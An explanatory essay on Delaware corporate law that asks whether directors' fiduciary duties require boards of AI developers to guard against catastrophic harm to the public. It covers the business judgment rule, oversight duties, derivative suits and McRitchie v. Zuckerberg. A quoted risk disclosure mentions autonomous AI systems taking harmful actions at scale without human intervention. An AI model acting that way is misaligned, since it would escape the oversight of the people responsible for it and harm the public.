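# Directors' duties to shareholders and AI harms that fall on the public

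## What directors owe, and who can hold them to it

Directors of an American corporation owe the corporation and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and loyalty. Most lawsuits over these duties are about money, for example a merger at too low a price or a contract that favored a director's own business. Companies that develop AI raise a less familiar problem, because the worst accidents their products could cause would mostly injure people who own no shares and have never dealt with the company.

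On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing. A prospectus describes what investors would be buying and what could go wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of business risks in the roughly 300-page filing. Alongside the usual warnings about competition and regulation, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that insurers, perhaps the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

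Disclosure of this kind helps investors value the shares, but it does not oblige anyone to reduce the danger. That is the job of the company's managers and, above them, the board. If a board knew of such a risk and ignored it, who, if anyone, could sue the directors?

### The corporation, its owners and its board

A corporation is a legal person that owns property, signs contracts and answers in court for its own debts and wrongs. Stockholders put up money in return for shares, which usually carry a vote in the election of directors and a claim on whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the directors, acting together as the board, either manage the company's business and affairs or direct those who do. In a large company, the board directs others. It appoints the chief executive and other officers, meets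 several times a year and reserves the biggest decisions for itself. Stockholders can vote directors out, but they cannot ordinarily order them to release a product or hold it back. Directors therefore hold wide power over other people's money, and fiduciary duty is the law's main check on how they use it.

Unless a company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise, section 102(b)(6) of the Delaware Code frees stockholders from the corporation's debts, except where their own conduct makes them liable. Someone who buys $1,000 of stock can lose $1,000 and no more. Without this rule, which lawyers call limited liability, few people would put savings into a business that strangers run. But the rule shifts some losses to the company's creditors, including anyone the company has injured. If the company's assets run out before it has compensated the people it injured, they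 generally cannot collect the rest from the stockholders, however rich those stockholders are.

The United States has no general federal company law. The law of the state where a company incorporates sets its directors' duties, wherever the company has its offices. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, but its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Delaware as its state of incorporation. More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 and nearly 70% of US companies going public are also incorporated there, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. Delaware has a specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, whose judges have written most of modern American corporate case law and whose decisions are appealed directly to the state's Supreme Court. The Division has an interest in promoting Delaware, which took in about $2.05 billion from business taxes and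 fees in fiscal 2025, but few corporate lawyers would dispute this description.

Some companies have left Delaware in recent years, but the movement, nicknamed "DExit", has stayed small. *More on "DExit"* (2026), a note for corporate lawyers, cites the limited number of proposals to reincorporate elsewhere and a sharp rise in Delaware incorporations during 2025. The state counted 74,716 new corporations that year, up from 58,313 the year before.

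### Care, loyalty and the restraint of courts

Delaware courts usually say that directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. The Court of Chancery's opinion in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024) cites more than a dozen Delaware Supreme Court decisions that say this in nearly the same words.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of what they can reasonably find out and give it real thought. Courts find a breach only when directors fall grossly short. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interest before any private one and to act in good faith, which rules out knowingly breaking the law on the company's behalf, even when doing so would be profitable.

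Those standards of conduct describe what directors should do. Judges review directors' decisions under a separate and very different standard, ordinarily the business judgment rule. This rule presumes that directors without a conflict of interest acted on an informed basis and in good faith. While the presumption holds, the court does not ask whether the decision was wise. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide for the public, refers in its subtitle to this policy of deference to directors who act loyally and carefully.

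A board might hear its safety staff argue against releasing a new AI model and its sales staff argue for it, ask questions for an afternoon, and vote to release. If the model then does the damage the safety staff predicted, a stockholder who can prove only that the vote was foolish will lose. To overcome the presumption, the stockholder must show that the directors had not informed themselves, stood to gain personally, or acted in bad faith. If most of the board had a personal stake in the release, the court may apply a much harsher test called entire fairness, under which the directors must prove that what they did was fair to the company.

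Judges have reasons to defer to directors. They review a decision after the damage, when the risk looks obvious, and they know less about the business than the directors do. Directors who had to pay whenever a risk turned out badly would also avoid risks that stockholders want them to take. These reasons depend on the same people bearing the losses and collecting the gains. The case for deference is therefore weaker when the losses fall on outsiders, but Delaware courts still apply the presumption.

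A stockholder who proves that directors were grossly careless may still collect nothing, because section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter. The clause frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most large public companies have one. It cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or a transaction that brought the director an improper personal benefit. It also protects officers less than directors. A chief executive can still be liable for carelessness in a suit brought on the corporation's behalf, so the chief executive could owe damages for a mistake when the outside directors who made the same mistake would not.

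Directors also have a duty of oversight. Under a line of cases that starts with the 1996 *Caremark* decision, they must make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system that reaches the board and to respond to the warnings it produces. Courts treat a breach of this duty as bad faith and therefore as disloyalty. According to ACC Docket's *Managing Caremark Risks*, this means exculpation clauses do not protect directors who breach it.

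### Who can bring the claim

Justice Felix Frankfurter of the US Supreme Court observed in 1943 that calling someone a fiduciary settles very little. A court still has to ask to whom the person owes the duty, what the duty demands, how the person fell short and what follows from the breach. Laster used these questions to frame any fiduciary claim. For a claim to survive a motion to dismiss, the defendant must owe the duty to the plaintiff or to someone on whose behalf the law allows the plaintiff to sue.

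When directors harm a company, the company should sue, but the board that controls its lawsuits is also the defendant. A derivative suit addresses this conflict by letting a stockholder bring the claim on the company's behalf. Any money recovered goes to the company.

*Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (Veasey, 2004) is the leading case on when a suit is derivative. Two stockholders of the investment bank complained that its directors had agreed to delay a takeover at $90 a share by 22 days, which deprived them of the use of their money in the meantime. The decision replaced a muddled body of precedent with two questions: who suffered the harm, the corporation or the stockholders individually, and who would receive the recovery. If the answer to both is the corporation, the claim is derivative. The two stockholders would have lost under either classification, because they had no right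 to be paid sooner. When the share price falls because the company has lost money, the loss is the company's and does not count as a separate injury to the stockholder.

A shareholder who brings a derivative suit must keep the shares throughout the case, must first ask the board to bring the claim itself or explain in detail why asking would be futile, and needs the court's approval for any settlement. Section 327 of the Delaware Code also requires the plaintiff to have held stock at the time of the wrong, which stops people from buying shares in order to sue over it. A single share is ordinarily enough, as the H2O casebook note *DGCL § 327* points out.

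An invented case shows how these rules treat different people affected by an accident. Northgate sells an AI system that steers delivery vans. One van hits Ana, a cyclist with no connection to the company, and her injuries cost her $3 million. Northgate's directors had never asked for a report on crashes. Ana sues Northgate for negligence and wins the $3 million. Northgate spends another $17 million on a recall, so the accident costs it $20 million, or $2 for each of its 10 million shares.

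Ana cannot sue the directors for breach of fiduciary duty, because they never owed her that duty. If a director had personally ordered the brakes disabled, she might have an ordinary injury claim against that director, but it would rest on what the director did to her, not on any duty of oversight. Buying a share of Northgate now would not help her, because she did not own it when the wrong took place.

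Ben has owned 100 shares throughout, and they are now worth $200 less in total. He can bring a derivative suit on the ground that the directors ignored safety. If he overcomes all the obstacles above, the directors or their insurers could have to pay up to $20 million to Northgate. Ben would get back perhaps $200 in the value of his shares, and Ana would get nothing from the suit.

Now suppose that Ana had lost her case, perhaps because she could not prove what the software did in the last second before the crash, and that Northgate had recalled nothing. Her injuries would be the same and the directors would have been just as inattentive. But Northgate would have lost nothing, so Ben would have no damages to recover on its behalf. Damages in a derivative suit are based on the harm to the company, which can differ greatly from the harm to everyone else.

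### The argument in premises

From these rules one can build a short argument that catastrophic AI risk is, in itself, no concern of a director's legal duty:

1. Directors owe their fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders. The section "Whose interests count" tests this premise against an attempt to give "stockholders" a much broader meaning, and the section after it asks what directors may do for other people when no duty compels them.
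2. Oversight is part of those duties, so directors owe it to the corporation and its stockholders as well. "What the duty of oversight covers" examines this premise in the case law, and "How safety laws turn public harm into a board duty" looks at what happens when a statute orders the company to protect outsiders.
3. A catastrophe caused by an AI system would do most of its harm to people who are neither the corporation nor its stockholders. The two sections on liability ask how much of that harm would return to the company as a bill, and how much would exceed anything the company could pay.
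4. Therefore the duty of oversight does not require directors to prevent that harm as such.

The third premise describes what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on outsiders and is not reflected in its price. Laster gave the standard example of a factory that can choose between a cheap, dirty process and an expensive, clean one. The owners keep all the savings from the dirty process but breathe only a little of the smoke. With AI the imbalance could be far greater, because a company can lose no more than everything it has, while the damage it causes is not limited to that amount.

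By law, directors serve stockholders as investors in the company. Their duty does not cover a disaster on the scale of human extinction just because it would kill the stockholders too, since stockholders share their interest in staying alive with the rest of the public.

The words "as such" matter in the conclusion because the premises show only that harm to the public does not by itself engage the directors' duty. They leave open whether the same harm engages it indirectly, by breaking a law that binds the company or exposing the company to claims that could ruin it. In the Northgate case, the directors' neglect of crash reports harmed the company once Ana won her $3 million. A lawyer who told a board that it had no legal reason to consider public safety would be overlooking this indirect connection.

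The argument also concerns the ordinary corporation, but two of the best-known AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are public benefit corporations, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) noted. Their directors must balance profit against the interests of people the company affects and against a stated public purpose. A later section considers whether anyone outside the company can enforce that promise. The ordinary rules come first because the public benefit form modifies them but leaves many in place, including the derivative suit.

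## Whose interests count: the company's investors, not the economy

Many people who own shares in a large American company also own shares in hundreds of others, usually through a pension or an index fund. If that company makes money by damaging the rest of the economy, they may lose more on their other shares than they gain on this one. A catastrophe caused by an AI system, for example, would hurt nearly every portfolio in the country. A stockholder could therefore argue that directors who owe duties to "stockholders" must avoid damaging the economy. Directors would still serve only the corporation and its stockholders, as in the first premise, but that premise would no longer exclude much harm to the economy from their duties.

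James McRitchie, a longtime campaigner for shareholder rights, sued Meta's directors on this theory in October 2022. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that urges investors to look at returns across the whole market, supported him (Ervine, 2024, *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific*). Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, on April 30, 2024. No Delaware judge had explicitly decided the point before.

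### The complaint against Meta

When a court decides whether to dismiss a case at the outset, it assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. McRitchie took most of his allegations from newspaper reports based on internal documents that a Meta whistleblower had disclosed.

About 3.59 billion people, 43% of the world's population, used Meta's platforms every month. In 2021 the company made a profit of $39.3 billion on revenue of $118 billion, and almost all of that revenue came from advertising. People who spend more time on the platforms see more advertisements, and McRitchie alleged that management had put this "engagement" ahead of safety. Meta's researchers had found that Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. Staff had warned that a change in how Facebook ranked posts was making it "an angrier place", and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive,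 had refused fixes that would have reduced engagement. The complaint also covered human traffickers and drug cartels who used the platforms, and false claims about COVID-19 vaccines.

At the 2022 annual meeting, stockholders made four proposals about harms of this kind. The board opposed all four, citing the $5 billion Meta had spent on safety. McRitchie replied that the company had spent $44 billion buying back shares in 2021 alone. That comparison makes it hard to argue that Meta could not have afforded to spend more on safety, though it doesn't show how much would have been enough.

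Meta's ownership also mattered to the case. Institutions, most of them broadly diversified, held 75% of the publicly traded shares. Zuckerberg held 13.6% of the company's equity, but most of his shares carried ten votes each, which gave him majority control.

Alexander (2022), in *Lawsuit Against Meta Invokes Modern Portfolio Theory To Protect Diversified Shareholders*, stressed that the complaint did not allege that directors owed duties to Facebook's users or to the citizens of countries its platforms had destabilized, or that the conduct was bad for Meta's own finances. Alexander heads The Shareholder Commons and so was hardly neutral, but these omissions made the case an unusually clean test, because McRitchie had no claim if "stockholders" meant investors in Meta.

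### From stockholders to the whole economy

McRitchie's argument started from Modern Portfolio Theory, which dates from the 1950s. Investors who spread their money over many companies can earn the same expected return at less risk, because one company's bad luck tends to offset another's good luck. Prudent investors therefore diversify, and the law requires many institutions to do so. Diversified investors' returns depend mostly on the market as a whole and very little on any one company. McRitchie argued that, over long periods, the market rises and falls with gross domestic product. A typical Meta stockholder therefore in effect owns a small share of the economy, and directors who raise Meta's profits at a greater cost to the economy leave that stockholder poorer. To serve stockholders, directors would have to manage the company in the interest of the whole economy.

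Suppose Northgate, an invented company, could save $10 million by skipping a round of safety tests, and that the extra accidents would cost other listed companies, such as insurers and retailers, $30 million. A pension fund that owns 1% of every listed company would gain $100,000 through Northgate and lose $300,000 on its other shares. A founder who owns 40% of Northgate and nothing else would gain $4 million. The fund would therefore want Northgate to run the tests, but its fellow stockholder, the founder, would not.

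McRitchie used this difference to attack the protection that the business judgment rule normally gives directors. Zuckerberg's wealth was almost entirely in Meta stock, and the company required even its outside directors to own at least $750,000 of it. If directors owed their duties to diversified investors, these concentrated holdings would be a conflict of interest, and courts would review the directors' decisions for entire fairness instead of applying the business judgment rule. The directors could recover the rule's protection by diversifying their holdings. Laster pointed out that until they did, judges would have to decide whether a company's business decisions had harmed the economy.

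McRitchie recognized that this would be a large change and proposed a pilot. It would apply the diversified-investor model only to "systemically significant" corporations, those whose operations have an outsized effect on the economy, with Meta as the model case. The largest AI developers would be obvious candidates too.

### Why the court dismissed the suit

Laster read "its" in the standard phrase "the corporation and its stockholders" to mean that directors serve people as investors in that one company. This is the single-firm model. Earlier judges had never spelled it out because nobody had doubted it. The Court of Chancery also could not choose another model, because it is bound by Delaware Supreme Court decisions that rest on this one.

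In *Unocal* (1985), a case about an oil company resisting a hostile takeover, the Delaware Supreme Court let directors weigh a bid's effects on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the community, but it still defined their duty as one to the corporation's stockholders. *Revlon*, decided eight months later, narrowed that latitude for companies that are up for sale, as the next section discusses.

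Creditors came closest to winning a duty of their own. In *Gheewalla* (2007), a creditor sued the directors of a company that it described as insolvent or nearly so, arguing that they had favored one side's agenda over the company's interests. The Supreme Court held that directors of a solvent company owe creditors nothing beyond what their contracts provide, even when insolvency is close. Once a company is insolvent, creditors may bring a derivative suit, but they still have no fiduciary claim of their own.

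The reason is who gains or loses when the company's value changes. Take a company worth $100 million with debts of $70 million. The remaining $30 million belongs to the stockholders, so how well the directors run the company affects what they get. If the company's value falls to $60 million and lenders with priority take $50 million, only $10 million remains for ordinary creditors who are owed $20 million. These creditors now bear the next loss, and the law lets them sue on the company's behalf. This could matter after a large accident, because people with unpaid court judgments are creditors. If Northgate became insolvent, Ana, the injured cyclist, could sue its directors on its behalf, which she can't do while it is solvent. In a bankruptcy, however, a trustee would usually control the claim, and any recovery would go to the company for distribution among all its creditors.

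McRitchie's position is closer to cases in which stockholders complained of harm in some other capacity. *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010) concerned two retired executives whose former employer was selling a business unit for a price equal to about $700 a share. Before the sale closed, the company used a contractual right to buy back retirees' stock at $162.46 a share, which left $60 million more for the other stockholders. The Supreme Court held that the directors owed the retirees no fiduciary duty in deciding to buy back the stock, because the buyback concerned the retirees' contract rights and not the rights all stockholders shared. In *Riblet v. Nagy* (1996), the majority holders fired a chief executive who owned 15% of the stock. He could sue over his employment contract, but losing his job did not wrong him as a stockholder. Laster reasoned that owning shares in other companies is another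 such capacity, and that directors need not consider it for its own sake.

Takeover law is perhaps the best evidence. When one company buys another at a premium, the buyer's stockholders pay that premium to the seller's stockholders. Someone who owns both companies in proportion neither gains nor loses from the premium, and should care only whether the combined business will be worth more. Yet Delaware courts spend months examining whether directors got a good enough price. In the litigation over Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, for example, they judged whether the deal was fair to Tesla's stockholders without asking how many of them also owned SolarCity.

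Contrary to McRitchie, courts also treat a director's large stake in the company as a reason to trust the director, because they presume that the director will try harder to make the company succeed.

One can object that much of this is inferred from silence. No party in those cases argued for the diversified-investor model, so the Supreme Court never considered it. But the silence is hard to explain in the takeover cases, which were concerned with price, because price would have mattered little if McRitchie was right.

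Laster also traced the duty back to *Robinson v. Smith*, an 1832 New York case in which directors had obtained a charter to mine coal and then used the stockholders' money to speculate in stocks. The court held that such directors were liable as trustees for the loss. The duty arose because stockholders had entrusted capital to the company, and it extended only to that capital, not to what Laster called their "hopes and dreams."

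The best-known statement of directors' purpose comes from *Dodge v. Ford*, a Michigan decision of 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends although the Ford Motor Company had plenty of cash, and said he wanted to lower the price of cars and spread the benefits of industry more widely. The Dodge brothers, minority stockholders, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay a large dividend but refused to block Ford's plans for expansion. It declared that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Lawyers still argue about how far that statement is binding, and a Michigan ruling does not bind Delaware courts. There is little dispute, though, that the court meant the profit Ford's stockholders made from Ford itself.

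E. Merrick Dodd, a Harvard professor who argued in 1932 that corporations should serve society as well as their stockholders, conceded that the law at the time made directors fiduciaries of the stockholders alone. He hoped public opinion would change the law, but that did not happen in Delaware.

McRitchie also alleged a failure of oversight. He claimed that Meta's board had no system for tracking the damage the company did to its stockholders' other investments, and that it had ignored warnings in the newspapers. This claim failed with the rest, because directors have no duty to monitor harm to portfolios if they have no duty to protect them. If McRitchie had been right about the duty, Meta's exculpation clause would not have protected the directors from liability, because knowingly pursuing the wrong goal could amount to bad faith.

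No appeal or later decision appears to have changed the ruling. The legal database Midpage lists no subsequent history for Laster's opinion, and scholars who debated it at Columbia Law School in February 2025 treated it as the law in force, as recorded in ECGI's *Panel 3*. It is still a trial court decision, and the Delaware Supreme Court could in principle disagree, but it would have to explain away many of its own precedents.

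### "A poor vehicle" for externalities

Laster thought McRitchie's best point was that the single-firm model encourages externalities. He called this a serious concern but said company law was "a poor vehicle" for dealing with it. A legislature that wants less pollution can ban it, tax it or subsidize cleaner methods. Such laws apply to every polluter, whatever state it incorporated in and whoever owns its shares. Company law can support them through its rule against knowingly breaking the law for profit, which a later section examines.

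The reason for this answer is that states compete for incorporations. Delaware has about a million inhabitants and a small economy, and no company has to use its law. If its legislature tried to regulate externalities for the whole country, companies that disliked the result could reincorporate in another state and keep causing the same harm, and Delaware would lose their fees.

Although "DExit" has stayed small, the fear of departures seems real. Lipton (2025), in *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy*, cites news stories from 2024 and early 2025 about Elon Musk's interest in moving Tesla to Texas and about other companies with reasons to leave. In March 2025 Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21, which, as Potter Anderson's *2025 Year in Review* describes, created safe harbors for transactions in which insiders have a conflict of interest and changed the rules on stockholders' demands for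 company records. The state's Supreme Court has upheld it. The bill did not change whom directors serve, but a state that loosened the rules for controlling stockholders amid fear of departures is unlikely to hold them responsible for effects on the national economy.

This reasoning applies only to the states, since a federal rule would still bind a company that moved from Delaware to Texas, though not one that moved abroad. The reasoning also depends on somebody else regulating companies. Laster relied on two articles that Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wrote while still a judge, urging reformers to seek stronger regulation instead of pretending that directors already serve the public. But since leaving the bench, Strine has argued that companies use their political power to weaken that regulation, which makes it natural for reformers to turn to company law. Even so, Laster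 notes in the opinion, Strine has not called for redirecting directors' duties away from their own company's stockholders. Because the court leaves protecting the public to regulation, there is a gap for AI wherever legislatures have not yet acted.

### Would owners of the whole market protect the public?

Even if a legislature adopted the diversified-investor model, the public would not necessarily be safer. Kahan and Rock (2023) call the broader movement "welfarism", meaning the use of corporate governance to promote general welfare where politics has failed to. They see what they call a dark side, because a company that expands its output may take business from rivals that the same investors own. Imagine two airlines that each earn $50 million a year while they compete. If both cut flights and raise fares, each might earn $60 million. A fund that owns both would be $20 million better off,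 while passengers would pay more and some would stay at home. Directors who served portfolios would therefore have a reason to want the outcome that competition law exists to prevent.

A decision by several AI developers to delay their new models would be ambiguous in the same way. The delay might reduce a real danger, or it might keep prices high, and investors who owned shares in all of the developers could profit from the higher prices even if the danger was imaginary.

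*Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon 2022) argues that when investors press a company to reduce a danger large enough to affect the whole market, they are not gaining at the public's expense, as they would from a cartel. Financial economists distinguish idiosyncratic risk, which affects one company and largely disappears in a diversified portfolio, from systematic risk, which affects the whole market and cannot be diversified away. A price war between airlines is idiosyncratic, while a financial crisis or severe climate change is systematic and hurts workers and consumers along with investors.

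*Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon, 2023), a reply to Kahan and Rock, uses Lehman Brothers as its test case. The investment bank's collapse in 2008 deepened the financial crisis. Someone who owned only Lehman shares stood to gain from the bank's risky bets and could lose no more than the value of those shares. Someone who owned the whole market had the same small share of the upside but suffered massive losses on other holdings when the bank failed. Investors in an AI company whose product might cause a disaster face much the same choice. Those who own the whole market have a financial reason to want more caution than a founder does.

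Gordon, a Columbia law professor, uses this reply to defend investors who press for caution and boards that listen. The reply does not show that a court should *compel* boards to listen, and Gordon agrees with the court on that point, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024). Kahan and Rock also raised the practical objection that if ExxonMobil pumped less oil, a state-owned producer such as Aramco could pump more. Gordon concedes that this may discourage investors from asking for restraint. One AI developer's restraint could be just as futile if a competitor released a similar system a few months later.

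Directors would also struggle to know whose portfolio to serve, because investors hold different mixes of assets and a decision that helps one mix may hurt another. Richard Booth, a law professor whom McRitchie had cited in support, in fact defended the single-firm model partly for this reason.

A more basic weakness is that portfolios reflect only some kinds of harm. Robert Bartlett and Ryan Bubb argue in *Corporate Social Responsibility Through Shareholder Governance* that portfolios capture a small portion of externalities such as pollution. In the Northgate example, the fund's $300,000 loss reflected costs to insurers and retailers. It did not include Ana's pain, and it included her medical bills only if a listed company had to pay them. Gordon likewise acknowledges that real people have interests apart from their portfolios and that a minority of them own most of the shares. A portfolio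 would reflect much more of the harm from an AI catastrophe than from a bicycle accident, since the catastrophe would destroy the value of a great many companies. But a portfolio, like a single company, can lose only what it is worth, and once it had lost that much, further deaths would add nothing to the loss that directors had to consider.

### Stockholders as human beings

Under Delaware law, the interest of stockholders means the value of their shares in one company, while McRitchie took it to mean the value of everything they own. Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Luigi Zingales, a finance professor, propose a third reading in *Companies should maximize shareholder welfare not market value*. They argue that stockholders also care about clean air and what happens to strangers, and that companies should serve their welfare as a whole.

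In *Maximizing shareholder welfare*, Mejia and Bonaldi (2025) aim to revise a division of labor associated with the economist Milton Friedman. On Friedman's view, a company should make as much money as it lawfully can, and stockholders who want to do good can give their dividends away. This works if stockholders can repair a harm for about what the company would have spent to avoid it, but often they can't. If a $1 million filter would prevent a spill that costs $20 million to clean up, stockholders who care about the river would rather have the company buy the filter than receive an extra $1 million to donate. The gap is even greater when a catastrophe kills people, because donations can't undo the deaths.

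Hart and Zingales would have directors learn what stockholders care about by letting them vote on it. They worry about "amoral drift", which can happen when a bidder offers a high price for a company in order to run it less scrupulously. Each small stockholder knows that selling a few shares will hardly affect whether the bid succeeds, so even those who would have voted against the plan sell. In a vote, stockholders would decide together. Hart and Zingales would also redefine fiduciary duty as a duty to maximize welfare, so that fund managers did not feel bound to support harmful but profitable decisions.

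This reading overlaps with McRitchie's, since people's wealth is part of their welfare, and Alexander quotes Hart and Zingales in support of the complaint. It is broader, because an injury can count even if it costs no company anything. But stockholders might not give such injuries much weight. Bartlett and Bubb find that stockholders' social preferences are "conflicted, muted" and often favor *less* protection for others than the law already provides. Votes also come with shares, so Zuckerberg could have outvoted all other Meta stockholders combined, and people who own no shares, including most of the world's population, would have no vote.

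Under Delaware law, neither of the wider readings creates a duty for directors. The court in *McRitchie* held that directors' duties do not extend to stockholders' other investments, and the same reasoning excludes stockholders' interests as customers, employees and neighbors.

### Writing a different duty into the charter

However, the single-firm model is a default that founders can change. Laster set out three kinds of charter provision, with sample wording, that would give McRitchie what he wanted at any company that adopted them.

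A *limited purpose clause* under section 102(a)(3) of Delaware's corporation statute restricts the business a company may pursue. Most charters allow any lawful activity, but a charter could permit only businesses that benefit diversified investors and do not enrich the company at the economy's expense. Directors would still seek profit, but only within that limit, and a stockholder could ask a court to declare acts outside it void.

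Section 102(b)(1) allows a charter to limit directors' powers, so it could let directors use their powers only to promote the welfare of diversified investors. If they still had some duty to maximize the company's own value, they could pursue it only in ways that also promoted those investors' welfare.

The most direct method is to rewrite the duty in the charter. Section 141(a), the source of the board's authority, lets the charter change that authority. Since directors' duties follow from it, the charter should be able to change the duties too, and could state that directors owe them for the benefit of stockholders as diversified investors. Laster supported this with the example of public benefit corporations, for which the legislature has already altered directors' duties. An ordinary charter should be able to alter them in similar terms. The same logic suggests that an AI developer's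 charter could name public safety as a limit or a goal, although the opinion did not discuss that case.

No one has challenged any of the three sample clauses in court, and Laster described their effects cautiously, writing that the last "would seem to" shift the duty. The dismissal did not depend on the clauses.

A larger doubt is whether anyone would adopt such clauses. Laster expected that if investors valued them, companies that had them could raise money more cheaply. But an investor who owns the whole market benefits from one company's restraint through the other shares in the portfolio, without buying that company's stock or paying extra for it, so the restraint may not raise the company's share price. Amending an existing company's charter also ordinarily requires a proposal from the board and approval by a majority of the voting power, which at Meta would have required Zuckerberg's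 consent.

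## What a board may do for the public without being obliged to

A board that wants to protect the public does not usually need a special charter clause. A Delaware court would almost never find that a chief executive broke the law by turning down a profitable but dangerous product, provided the board can connect its caution to the company's long-term value. McRitchie lost when he asked a court to require Meta's directors to weigh harm to the wider economy, but whether directors may choose to weigh such harm is a separate question. Popular accounts of a "duty to maximize profit" tend to confuse the two questions, and they treat turning down such a product as illegal.

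### Baseball in the daytime

The classic example is *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, which an Illinois appeals court decided in 1968. By 1966, 19 of the 20 major-league baseball teams played home games at night, when more people could attend. The exception was the Chicago Cubs, a Delaware corporation whose stadium, Wrigley Field, had no lights. The team was losing money on baseball, and Shlensky, a minority stockholder, sued the directors to make them install lights and pay damages.

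Philip Wrigley, the company's president, owned about 80% of the stock. According to the complaint, he believed that baseball was a "daytime sport" and that night games would harm the surrounding neighborhood. It also alleged that he had admitted he did not care whether lights would help the Cubs financially.

Shlensky still lost, because the decision was the directors' to make and his complaint showed no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest. He had also failed to allege that night games would leave the company better off after all the extra costs. The judges themselves suggested business reasons for Wrigley's decision: fans might avoid a stadium in a declining neighborhood, and the stadium might lose value. They stressed that they were not calling the decision correct.

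Delaware courts apply much the same test. Suppose Northgate, the fictional maker of self-driving software, spends $10 million on safety tests that no law requires. If a stockholder sues, the directors can answer that accidents drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. They do not have to prove that the tests will save the company more than $10 million, because it is enough that a rational board could have thought so.

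### Gordon and Strine on what the permission is for

Jeffrey Gordon, the Columbia professor who agreed with the dismissal of McRitchie's suit, argues in his CLS Blue Sky Blog article "Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes" that courts cannot compel a board to reduce externalities, but a board may decide to avoid them, partly because its diversified investors want it to. The business judgment rule will protect that decision. Stockholders who dislike the policy can vote for other directors, and Gordon regards that vote, not a judge's review, as the proper check.

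Gordon thinks the wording of the *McRitchie* opinion obscures this and that the court's rhetoric "goes too far". Meta's directors had argued that Delaware law *requires* them to manage the company for its own investors, as investors in that company. Laster agreed so firmly that a nervous board might conclude it must ignore harm to everyone else.

Gordon points out that boards already accommodate their stockholders' outside interests. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), an oil company that wanted cash for other investments made its Venezuelan subsidiary pay out almost all its profits as dividends, which kept the subsidiary from expanding elsewhere. The Delaware Supreme Court still applied the business judgment rule, because the minority stockholders had received the same dividend per share. Boards also routinely adopt the voting rules and committee structures that large funds prefer, even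 when directors think another arrangement would suit their company better. Gordon reasons that if directors may defer to investors on these matters, they may also defer to investors who fear a disaster that would hit the whole market.

This argument is persuasive about what courts will tolerate, but less so about what directors should aim for. The court in *Sinclair* declined to second-guess a dividend. It did not go so far as to hold that directors may run a company to benefit its owners' other investments.

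Leo Strine, the former Delaware chief justice, holds that other interests count only as a means to stockholders' welfare. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* quotes him explaining that a company may give to charity or pay higher wages than it has to because such spending is "rationalized as producing greater profits over the long-term". Miller (2023) is blunter, and calls it "shocking" that eminent professors have for decades claimed that Delaware directors may benefit others at stockholders' long-term expense. The law professors Lyman Johnson and David Millon disagree with Strine. His reply to them, *Corporate Power Is Corporate Purpose II*, quotes them as writing that company law gives boards broad discretion to temper the pursuit of profit "by regard for other values".

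Strine wants regulation to protect the public. In *Our Continuing Struggle with the Idea That For-Profit Corporations Seek Profit*, Strine (2012) argued that it is naive to expect companies to restrain themselves. One of his examples is BP, whose well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in 2010. BP stood to keep all the profits of aggressive drilling, while other people would bear most of the environmental risk. He cites a news report that BP spent $29 million over three years on research into safer drilling, while BP and four other oil companies spent $33.8 billion on exploration. Comparing one company's research with five companies' exploration exaggerates the gap, but a fifth of $33.8 billion is still more than 200 times $29 million.

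Strine's reading fits the wording of the precedents better. In most lawsuits the disagreement would make no difference, because a well-advised board will give a long-term business reason for its caution and the judge will not test it closely. It matters when directors say openly that stockholders will not benefit, or when the company is for sale.

### Where the permission runs out

Craigslist, the classified-advertising website, gave away most of its services, and its controlling stockholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, wanted to keep it that way. The auction company eBay had bought a minority stake and later launched a competing site. In 2008 Newmark and Buckmaster responded with a rights plan, or "poison pill", which makes it prohibitively expensive for an outsider to acquire more than a set share of a company. The plan kept eBay from selling its stake as a single block. Newmark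 and Buckmaster said they adopted it to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

In *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 Delaware opinion, Chancellor William Chandler canceled the plan. He admired Newmark and Buckmaster's wish to serve communities, but held that concern for other interests "must lead at some point to value for stockholders". "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. The two men had accepted eBay's money and then openly rejected that goal. Chandler also found that their real motive was to punish eBay for competing.

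The ruling is narrower than these lines suggest. Courts review poison pills under a stricter test than the business judgment rule, and directors must prove that they responded reasonably to a genuine threat. Newmark and Buckmaster therefore had to prove a business reason, while the court in Wrigley's case was satisfied with one it could imagine, despite his alleged indifference to money. The two craigslist directors had also staggered the board's elections, so eBay could no longer fill a seat on its own. Chandler reviewed that change under the business judgment rule and let it stand. He also did not order craigslist to charge for more of its advertisements, and he noted that the two men could preserve its culture for as long as they kept control.

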